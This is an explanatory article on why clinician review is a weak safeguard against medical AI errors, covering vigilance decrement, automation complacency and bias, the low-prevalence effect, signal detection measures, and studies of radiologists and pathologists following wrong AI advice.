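# Designing clinical AI for clinicians whose attention lapses

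## Why not rely on clinicians to catch a machine's errors?

People usually rely on clinician review to protect patients from a medical AI system's errors. A clinician must check and approve the system's output before it takes effect, an arrangement often called having a "clinician in the loop". *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, gives an example of what this can involve. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may go through a biopsy and further care they didn't need. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the decision, justify forgoing the biopsy and reassure the patient. If the doctor overrides the flag and the tool proves right, the patient's cancer care is delayed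 and the doctor may be liable.

When a clinician and a machine disagree, it is hard to tell from outside which to believe. Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *The AI "goalkeeper"* reports that nodules turn up in as many as half of the people who have any imaging of the neck, that most thyroid cancers grow very slowly, and that doctors differ about whom to biopsy. *The human variable* (2026) attributes much of the variation in ultrasound diagnosis to the operator's experience and scanning technique. AI tools have an uneven record too. S-Detect, which reads thyroid ultrasound, had looked useful in earlier work, but *The current landscape of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of thyroid nodules* reports that its performance did not generalise across kinds of disease and levels of user experience.

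This is a fairly easy case for clinician review. The endocrinologist looked at the nodule and formed an opinion, so the disagreement with the AI is easy to see. In much clinical work, the clinician sees the AI's answer first, and if it is wrong but plausible, nothing prompts them to check it.

### What checking involves

How clinicians check a system depends on what it produces. An image reader marks suspected disease on an X-ray, mammogram or ultrasound, and checking it means looking at the image again, including the unmarked parts. A risk alert uses the patient's record to calculate the chance of a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and warns staff when that chance passes a threshold. Staff can check a warning by going to the bedside, but they get no warning to check when a patient's calculated risk stays low.

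Diagnostic chat systems run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting likely next words. They return a list of possible diagnoses or a reasoned opinion, and the clinician has to judge a fluent argument and think of any diagnosis it omits. Drafting tools write replies to patients' messages or turn a recording of a visit into a clinical note. The clinician then proofreads the text, mainly against their memory of the visit. Shared CAIRE, a research project on how clinicians use AI decision support, also studied tools that deal with patients outside the consulting room, where the clinician approves or vetoes the decision later.

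AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the common element as a change of role. Clinicians who used to produce the diagnosis or the letter now accept, reject or revise one produced by a machine, and they become the "final filter" before it reaches the patient. AHRQ cites earlier studies in which 70% of the notes from automated scribes contained errors and 7.1% of drafted replies to patients posed a severe risk of harm. Those rates come from older models, and today's may well be lower. The second rate is harder for a reviewer to deal with, because about thirteen in fourteen drafts posed no such risk. AHRQ also notes that people remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so a doctor who leaves the note to an automated scribe may remember less of the visit and have less to check the note against.

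In their commentary in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande and two co-authors list four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. Time is the hardest of these to provide. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* notes that manufacturers often don't make clear whether clinicians should rely on the output or first evaluate the case independently. Hardian advises device makers and wants less mandatory review, so it has an interest here, but the ambiguity is real. Relying on the output means not checking it, but a clinician who repeats the whole reading saves no time by using the AI.

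### The vocabulary of missed errors

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Suppose an image reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer. It flags nine of the cancers and misses one. It also flags 99 of the 990 scans without cancer. The radiologist then reviews 108 flagged scans, nine of which show cancer, and 892 cleared scans that include the missed cancer.

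A radiologist who recalls one of the 99 healthy women for a biopsy because of the flag makes a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. A radiologist who misses the cancer among the 892 because the system did not flag it makes an omission error. Risk alerts can also cause omission errors, though less obviously. AHRQ describes a hypothetical sepsis model trained on data in which most cases came from intensive care. The model treats being in intensive care as a sign of sepsis and underestimates the risk on ordinary wards. A doctor there who is reassured by the absence of an alert would miss a patient with sepsis.

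Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they monitor for them. Late in a long session reviewing scans the machine has cleared, a radiologist misses a tumour that would have been obvious at the start. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants, typically because it has been reliable. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in two hundred drafted notes signs the next one after a glance, and may do so even first thing in the morning, before fatigue sets in. AHRQ also calls this second effect "vigilance decrement", but it results from the system's track record rather than from hours on the task, so a rest break that might help with vigilance decrement would do little for complacency.

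Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the other evidence justifies. The endocrinologist would show it by seeing a plain cyst and ordering the biopsy anyway because of the flag. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), who reviewed complacency in healthcare, argue that a product sold as "decision support" is making the decision itself if its recommendation rests on more factors than any person could assess in a reasonable clinical time. The clinician cannot then adopt the recommendation as their own judgement. Pressure to see more patients also pushes clinicians to let the tool decide.

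### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers met this problem in factories and cockpits long before hospitals did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial process plants where a control system ran the process and a human operator stood by for trouble. She observed that designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with watching the machine and doing an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

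People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not closely monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

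Bainbridge also argued that even an attentive operator can't fully check an automatic controller. A plant installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to verify that it is doing the job well. The computer weighs more variables, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge asked how the operator can decide which of the computer's decisions to accept if human judgement was not good enough for the task.

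The half-hour limit applies only partly to a clinic. It concerns a person watching a nearly empty display, whereas a family doctor working through drafted replies sees a new patient's problem every minute or two. The radiologist with the 892 cleared scans is much closer to Bainbridge's operator. The argument about checking a superior system applies more directly. A hospital that buys an image reader because it finds cancers that radiologists overlook cannot expect the same radiologists to tell which of its extra findings are real just by looking again. They need other evidence, such as a biopsy or an earlier scan.

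Bainbridge thought the situation could be improved. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If people must monitor a computer's decisions, she wanted it to use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. She also expected the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, to require the greatest investment in training. Aviation's history supports some of this. AHRQ describes how autopilot turned pilots into supervisors in the 1970s and 1980s, which led to missed warnings, over-trust and a loss of manual skill. The industry then reduced these problems through research, redesign and training. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account and stresses that early automation made flying safer and more efficient even as it created new weaknesses.

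### The case against review as a safeguard

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) made the corresponding argument about clinical AI in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, published in *JAMA*. They argued that people err and their vigilance is unreliable, so human oversight is a weak way for a health system to make AI safe. They proposed design strategies that would make human vigilance more effective. AI models have improved greatly since 2024, but this does not answer the argument, which concerns human attention. By Bainbridge's reasoning, the improvement makes the problem worse, because reviewers of a better system have fewer errors to find and more reason to stop looking.

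Research on how to design such systems is still scattered. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review of 140 studies, found that the most common proposal, showing clinicians the reasons behind an output, appeared in only 24 of them. Training on how systems fail appeared in 14, and built-in ways to contest or override an output in 11. The interviewees in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* worried about "vigilance dependencies", meaning systems that work only if someone pays close attention all the time, as when a clinician must cross-check every area that an AI highlights on a chest X-ray. They wanted AI that checks the clinician's own reading in the background instead.

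The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, which lets hospitals deploy the systems quickly. Writing in the BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this recommendation also moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and cannot see how the software reached its result. They call it a "fragile assumption" that the same person can look after patients and reliably detect the errors of complex systems. A legal and policy expert in the interview study *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* compared the arrangement to a soccer team that sends "everybody off the field except the goalie".

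Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*. They argue that under time pressure, review often becomes cursory and symbolic. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises in *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), expects this to be worst in poorly funded settings, where care is most rushed. He would not abolish review overnight. While clinicians stay in the loop, he wants hospitals and regulators to give them clear, limited roles that they have some chance of filling.

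### What clinicians do catch

Clinicians know things about their patients that are not in any system's data. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that clears a patient for discharge with physiotherapy at home. The patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives in a walk-up building, with stairs at the entrance and more on the way to the bedroom. Anyone who had asked about the home would stop the discharge. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar advantage for radiologists who use PI-RADSAI, a system for reading prostate scans. They confirm, modify or reject its assessment using patient information that the algorithm does not have. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) says only that the clinician "presumably" knows the patient, and in an emergency department the two may have met just ten minutes earlier.

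The physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome must stay with clinicians however accurate AI becomes, as reported in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). One can accept their argument and still doubt that the same clinicians will spot a wrong number in a drafted letter. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to the tradition that Bainbridge helped to found, makes a more relevant objection, that safety specialists treat the variability of human performance as a liability even though few of their own solutions would work without people who adapt to what is in front of them.

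Clinicians also correct some errors when tested. The human-factors researcher Raj Ratwani, in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, described a study in which 25% of physicians caught an error in an AI-drafted message and the rest missed it. The physicians in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment published in November 2026, did better. They classified heart sounds with an AI whose reliability the experimenters lowered in steps until it was always wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the accuracy of the 48 physicians fell from about 81% to about 58%. Every correct answer in the last round contradicted the AI, so the catch rate (the share of the system's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects) was above half. That is a substantial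 share, but well short of what most patients would understand by "a doctor has checked this".

A clinician who checks a system for errors can also overrule it when it is right. An analysis of 52 studies, cited in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, found that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that AI alone outperforms people who have access to the same AI on some complex reasoning tasks, although such tasks are only a small part of what clinicians do.

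Clinicians are probably well placed to catch only the errors that arise because the system lacks a fact they know, like the stairs. To find a misread shadow on a scan or an invented dose in a fluent note, they have to reread the scan or look up the dose themselves, which is the work the hospital bought the system to save.

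## Why does attention fade when a system is usually right?

A radiologist who means to reread every scan that a machine has cleared may still do it badly, for any of three reasons. She may get worse at spotting cancers as the session goes on. She may miss cancers because there are so few to find. Or she may look less carefully because the machine has been right all month. Clinical writing often treats these as one problem, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

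### Decline over time

During the Second World War, Allied aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a US National Research Council book. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, a stand-in for the radar screen, observers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report when it occasionally took a double step. They reported clearly fewer double steps after the first half hour.

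Other laboratories found the same decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three early curves. In one, detection falls from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it falls from near 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Psychologists have offered many explanations. Resource theories hold that sustained attention uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. According to mind-wandering theories, the task is too monotonous to hold the observer's thoughts, so they drift elsewhere. An opportunity-cost account holds that the observer could be using their attention for other things. As the watch goes on and nothing turns up, the alternatives look better, staying on task feels harder, and the observer's attention lapses. Jerison and Pickett proposed an early version of this idea in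 1963, emphasising the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display.

None of these theories easily explains all of Mackworth's own results. A half-hour break reduced or abolished the decline, as a resource theory predicts, but so could a telephone call, which isn't a rest. The call's effect fits better with monotony or the pull of other activities. Urging observers to pay special attention had no effect, which is odd if they were choosing to stop attending, although an instruction to try harder doesn't make the watch more rewarding. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that each explanation has some truth but none is enough alone. This makes it hard to design a clinician's working day, because the theories imply different remedies: shorter sessions for depletion, a more engaging task for monotony, and removing competing demands for opportunity cost.

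### Seeing less, or saying "yes" less

An observer may report fewer targets because they can no longer tell targets from everything else, or because they now want more evidence before saying "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied to vigilance since the early 1960s, separates these two possibilities. It uses the hit rate H, the share of targets that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of non-targets that the observer wrongly reports as targets. In medical terms H is the observer's sensitivity, and F is one minus their specificity. The theory combines them in two formulas:

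d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d prime") measures how well the observer discriminates targets from non-targets. Psychologists also call it sensitivity, but it is different from medical sensitivity. The quantity c is the observer's criterion, which is zero when the observer favors neither "yes" nor "no" and positive when the observer is reluctant to say "yes".

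Suppose an observer starts a session with H at 0.84 and F at 0.16, so d′ is about 2 and c is 0. An hour later, H has dropped to 0.69 and F to 0.07. Since z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.07) about −1.5, d′ is still close to 2, while c has risen to about 0.5. The observer discriminates as well as before and has only become more reluctant to say "yes", although the drop in H alone would look like fading attention.

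If a reader examines 1,000 mammograms, ten of which show cancer, this change means they find about seven of the cancers instead of about eight, and recall 69 healthy women instead of 158. The share of scans they classify correctly rises from 84% to 93%, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would record an improvement even though its reader missed more cancers.

Researchers have long disputed how much of the vigilance decrement is really a change of criterion, and *The vigilance decrement* follows the dispute decade by decade. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explained at least part of the decline and often explained all of it. In 1995 See and colleagues examined 138 experimental conditions and found that d′ fell in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern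 laboratory tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms. The false-alarm rate then has no room to fall, so a pure change of criterion lowers only the hit rate, and the calculated d′ falls even though discrimination has not changed.

Another, simpler possibility is that the observer stops looking for a while. Someone who daydreams for a minute reports no real signals and raises no false alarms, which in the totals is hard to distinguish from a mixture of worse discrimination and a stricter criterion. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a method that could separate these three effects and found all of them. Another group applied the method to a large earlier dataset and found lapses where the original analysis had found a loss of discrimination. The difference matters in practice because a manager can try to shift a reader's criterion by changing what the reader expects or how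 much a miss matters, but this will not help a reader who isn't looking at the screen.

### When targets are rare

When targets are rare, people can also become reluctant to report one, even in a short session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people a simulated baggage-screening task and varied how often a target appeared. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found this "low-prevalence effect" with mammograms and pictures of skin lesions, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

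*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* compares searches in which 50% and 10% of the displays held a target. The hit rate was 0.58 at the higher frequency and 0.40 at the lower, while the false alarm rate fell from 0.02 to 0.004. Putting these group averages into the signal-detection formulas gives a d′ of about 2.3 for the frequent targets and 2.4 for the rare ones, so discrimination hardly changed. The criterion c rose from about 0.9 to about 1.5, which means that people were less willing to report a target when targets were rare.

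*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation with two thresholds. One is the amount of evidence a person needs before calling something a target, which rises when targets are rare. The other is how long a person will search before answering "nothing there". A reader who has learned that nearly every image is clear may therefore stop before reaching the tumour, or may see it and decide it is probably harmless.

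Feedback seems to matter a great deal. When targets are rare, people who learn after every image whether they were right see a long run of confirmed "no" answers and grow more reluctant to say "yes". Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on finding blast cells, immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Rarity made both novices and experts more reluctant to report a blast cell when they received feedback, but had no reliable effect on either group without it. In some simpler sorting tasks, people without feedback counted more things as targets when targets became scarce. Radiologists who clear a scan seldom find out the same day whether they were right, so experiments with instant feedback may exaggerate the effect of rarity in a reading room.

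*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to mind-wandering instead. Participants searched online for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The target appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the experimenters asked whether the person had just been thinking about the task or about something else. In the data from 60 participants, people missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind-wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If this holds up, much of the effect of rarity comes from boredom, and the usual criterion account is at best incomplete. But the participants got no feedback, and the blast-cell readers' criterion hardly moved without feedback, so the experiment was a weak test of the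 criterion account. A study that asked about mind-wandering both with and without feedback would test it more fairly.

Cancer is already far less frequent in screening than any target in that experiment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America. Sorting scans with AI makes cancer rarer still among the scans it clears. The image reader that cleared 892 of 1,000 mammograms missed one of the ten cancers, so cancer is about nine times rarer in the cleared scans a radiologist checks than in the full set. If the developer raises the reader's sensitivity from 90% to 99%, there is one cancer in roughly 9,000 cleared scans. That is much safer for patients, but it makes finding the remaining cancers a nearly hopeless job.

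Radiologists can keep looking at a mammogram until they choose to move on, whereas a missed blip or double step is gone in a moment. It is also reasonable for them to say "yes" less often when cancers are rare, because a faint shadow is then more likely to be harmless. But in screening, a missed cancer usually does far more harm than an unnecessary recall.

### When the system has been reliable

Automation complacency depends not only on how rarely the system errs but also on what else people have to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people ran a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it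 detected) stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine had changeable reliability. When people did the monitoring task alone, without the steering and fuel tasks, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

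The single-task result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. Participants who only watched gauges had the duller job, so monotony should have affected them more, but they did well. The failures came when watching competed with other work, which suggests that people moved their attention from the task that seemed not to need it to the tasks that did. A family doctor who approves drafted replies between patients is in much the same position as the participants with three tasks, while a radiologist in a quiet reading room is closer to those with one.

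The experiment mainly compared automation whose reliability was steady with automation whose reliability changed, and people seem to have watched the steady kind less closely because it was predictable. The experiment is often taken to show that people watch good automation less than bad, but some of the steady routines were poor. Predictability is still a problem for clinical AI, since hospitals try to buy systems that perform the same way every day.

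Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

However, checking a reliable system less may be rational. Attention is limited, and a person with three tasks should give the least to the one that rarely goes wrong. Suppose a full check of a drafted letter takes one minute. If one letter in 100 contains a serious error, a doctor who catches every error spends an average of 100 minutes checking for each one. If the rate is one in 1,000, catching each error takes nearly 17 hours, and patients would probably benefit more if the doctor spent that time on something else. To show that someone was complacent, one has to show that they checked less than the error rate and the stakes warranted, not just that they missed a failure.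 The flight simulation does not show this, because its participants also had to fly the aircraft.

Checking only some letters makes sense only if the doctor knows the error rate, and a doctor who rarely checks will struggle to notice when it changes. Suppose she checks one letter in 20, chosen at random, and a software update raises the rate of serious errors from one in 1,000 to one in 50. On average, 19 faulty letters will go out before she finds one, by which time about 1,000 letters will have passed through, 950 of them unread. Sampling can still be sensible if somebody sets the sampling rate and monitors the error rate. But clinician review is a different policy, under which the patient has been told that a doctor approved this particular letter, so a hospital that relies on sampling cannot count every signature as a check.

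### A test in English breast screening

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from laboratories. The best test of vigilance decrement in clinical work is *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), a trial covering 46 breast screening centres in England and almost 1.2 million women. At these centres, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median of 35 cases. If readers' attention fades towards the end of a batch, two readers working in the same order will both be tired when they reach the last women, but if one works backwards, every woman gets at least one reasonably fresh reader. The trial's software randomly assigned batches to be read in the same order or in opposite orders.

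Readers found cancer at almost the same rate whether they used opposite orders (0.88% of women) or the same order (0.87%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Earlier records had led the researchers to hope for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, but a benefit of that size is unlikely because it lies above the interval. The share of women recalled for further tests and the rate of disagreement between readers did not change either.

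In an unplanned analysis, the researchers then looked at how readers' performance changed within a batch. Individual readers found cancers at almost the same rate in the 40th case as in the first, but the share of women they recalled fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Differences in the women's ages and screening histories explained only part of this fall. *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), describes the change as an improvement because readers recalled fewer healthy women without missing more cancers.

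That is probably the right reading, but the formulas give some reason for caution. A reader who initially catches 85% of cancers, and who cuts recalls this much only by changing their criterion, would end up catching about 80%. The trial could not exclude a loss of that size within a batch. Its estimate of the odds of finding a cancer at the 40th case, relative to the first, was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.05. So readers may have warmed up and become more discriminating, or they may have become slightly more reluctant to say "yes". Either way, the trial found nothing like the drop in Mackworth's laboratory.

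Taylor-Phillips and colleagues consider several reasons for the difference. The readers were accredited specialists who read at least 5,000 cases a year, and their centres audited their results. They were also looking for real cancers. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, while the laboratory decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes, so the sessions may have been slightly too short for the full decline to appear. Nobody recorded when readers took breaks. At 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 where the system hid it.

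The trial is strong evidence against the common claim that medical image readers' attention fades within half an hour, but much weaker evidence about how clinicians review AI output. The readers were searching for cancer themselves, in a population where almost nine women in 1,000 had it. They were not rechecking scans that a reliable machine had already cleared, so the trial did not test complacency or how people read when AI sorting has made cancer much rarer. Each reader also had a colleague reading the same scans, which can affect how hard people look.

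### Breaks, varied work and handing tasks back

Laboratory evidence for breaks is good. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The evidence for breaks within a batch of breast screening cases is weaker. Recalls kept falling for up to 60 cases with no change in cancer detection, and Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the trial's researchers thought batches of up to 60 were likely to be beneficial. A compulsory pause every 20 cases might return readers to the point where they recall the largest number of healthy women. For longer sessions, or for scans that a machine has already cleared, the laboratory results are a better guide than a trial of half-hour batches, and a short break takes little time.

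Varied work can relieve monotony but make complacency worse. Mackworth's telephone call was a change of activity, and it helped. The steering and fuel tasks in the flight simulation were also a change from watching gauges, but people who had to do all three at once missed more failures. This suggests that clinicians should alternate tasks rather than combine them. A radiologist might spend half an hour on cleared scans with her messages switched off, then half an hour on something else. The case for alternating is not established, because it rests on combining two laboratory findings.

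Another kind of variety is in how often targets appear. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback. People became more willing to say a target was present, and the change lasted after the burst ended, as Caruso and colleagues recount. A clinic could imitate this by giving readers a brief set of training cases before a session, or by planting known cancers among the scans, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second reader. Mixing the AI's flagged scans with the cleared ones would probably achieve little if the flags stayed visible, because readers would still know which scans almost never show cancer.

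All of these methods shift the criterion, so they also increase false alarms. In one mammogram-reading experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses reversed the low-prevalence effect and made them too ready to see cancer. A hospital that gave such feedback would also be deceiving its staff about their performance.

Handing tasks back to people at intervals is meant to reduce complacency. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses "adaptive automation", in which control of a task moves between the person and the machine. Its proponents hoped to keep the benefits of automation without the loss of awareness that comes from leaving a system to run. The 1993 flight simulation gives the idea some indirect support, since people monitored the automatic routine better when its reliability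 changed every ten minutes. A hospital could switch its AI off for one session in ten, rather than make it unreliable on purpose, and have the radiologist read those scans alone before comparing her findings with the AI's. This would give her recent experience of the whole task and some evidence of where the AI goes wrong. However, patients in those sessions would wait longer for an AI reading, or go without one if the hospital skipped the comparison.

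## How often do clinicians follow a system that is wrong?

The readers in the English screening trial had no machine advising them, so the trial doesn't show what clinicians do with bad advice. To study that, researchers usually take cases whose answers they know, attach AI suggestions that are correct for some cases and wrong for others, and don't tell the clinicians which are which. Then they compare the clinicians' accuracy on the wrongly advised cases with their accuracy under correct advice or no advice.

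The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of a set of cases correctly alone, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. Wrong advice seems to lower accuracy by 35 percentage points compared with correct advice, but by only 15 compared with no advice. The other 20 points are help the doctor didn't get rather than harm. An experiment without an unaided comparison can't separate the two, or show how many of the doctor's mistakes would have happened anyway.

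### The mammography benchmark

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for categorising breast findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group.

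| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the share of the system's errors that the radiologists caught. Even the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, caught fewer than half. The radiologists also departed from about one in five of the correct suggestions, so they were not just copying. Copying every suggestion in the 40 test cases would have scored 70%. On these figures the inexperienced radiologists scored roughly 62%, so their review made the results worse.

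The experiment did not test how radiologists performed without advice, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists overstates how much wrong advice hurt their performance. They might have read only half of those mammograms correctly on their own. Suggestions that overstated the risk also influenced them most, and in a real clinic such mistakes lead to unnecessary biopsies more often than to missed cancers.

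### Measuring the unaided judgement first

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in pathology. Its 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with a working AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the researchers did not need to plant any errors.

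A sample needs about 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist judges a sample to be above 25% when it is below, the laboratory may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, about 7%, the participant had been right alone but then followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29, the participant had been wrong alone but then followed the AI to the right side. On this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it brought the estimates closer to the true values on average.

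The 7% can't be compared directly with the mammography figures, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right and those where the participant was already wrong. In neither case could the AI overturn a correct answer, so the share must be higher than 7% among the estimates where it could. However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who says 24% one week may well say 27% two weeks later. A group that read the images twice without AI would show how often this happens.

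Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, which is the pull that a first piece of information exerts on a person's own estimate. A simple model treats the final estimate F as a weighted average of the unaided estimate I and the AI's estimate A:

F = (1 − w)I + wA

Here w is the weight that the person gives to the AI, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting its answer. When the researchers fitted a model of this kind, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the participant's own had 0.55. If w is 0.44, a pathologist who would have said 20% alone and sees an AI estimate of 40% ends up at about 29%. That is on the other side of the sequencing threshold from her own estimate, although she never accepted the AI's answer. A hospital that counted overrides would see her disagreeing with the AI by 11 points and would probably take that as a sign of independence.

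Moving towards advice can be reasonable, because the average of two independent estimates is usually better than either. Participants also gave less weight to the AI when its estimates were poor. Part of the 0.44 may come from a more careful second look rather than the AI's influence. The pathologist and the AI were judging the same cells, so looking more carefully would tend to move the pathologist towards the truth, and therefore often towards the AI, even if the AI's estimate weren't shown.

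Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. The countdown raised the weight given to the AI from 0.41 to 0.48, but the number of overturned correct answers was 19 with or without it. The overturned estimates were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but with so few of them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied omission errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI.

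In another 14 cases, the AI had wrongly marked scans of healthy women. The readers' specificity on these cases rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, which would be unexpected if they were following the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers think people may dismiss false marks, and that developers should therefore concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

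Alternatively, the readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone, which would explain why they recalled fewer women from both sets of cases in the second round. The AI may have caused that reluctance by making lightly marked or unmarked scans look safe. But every reader worked alone first and with the AI second, so the experiment can't separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed between the rounds.

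### Experience and obvious errors

Experience helped in the mammography benchmark, but a large problem remained. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper divide. Twenty radiology residents were given 15 invented breast cases, each with a line stating the AI's estimate of cancer risk. For each case, half the residents saw an estimate that agreed with expert opinion, and the other half saw one 33 to 80 percentage points away from it.

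Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was misleading. For cancers, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%, among residents in years four and five, who had all finished a rotation in breast imaging.

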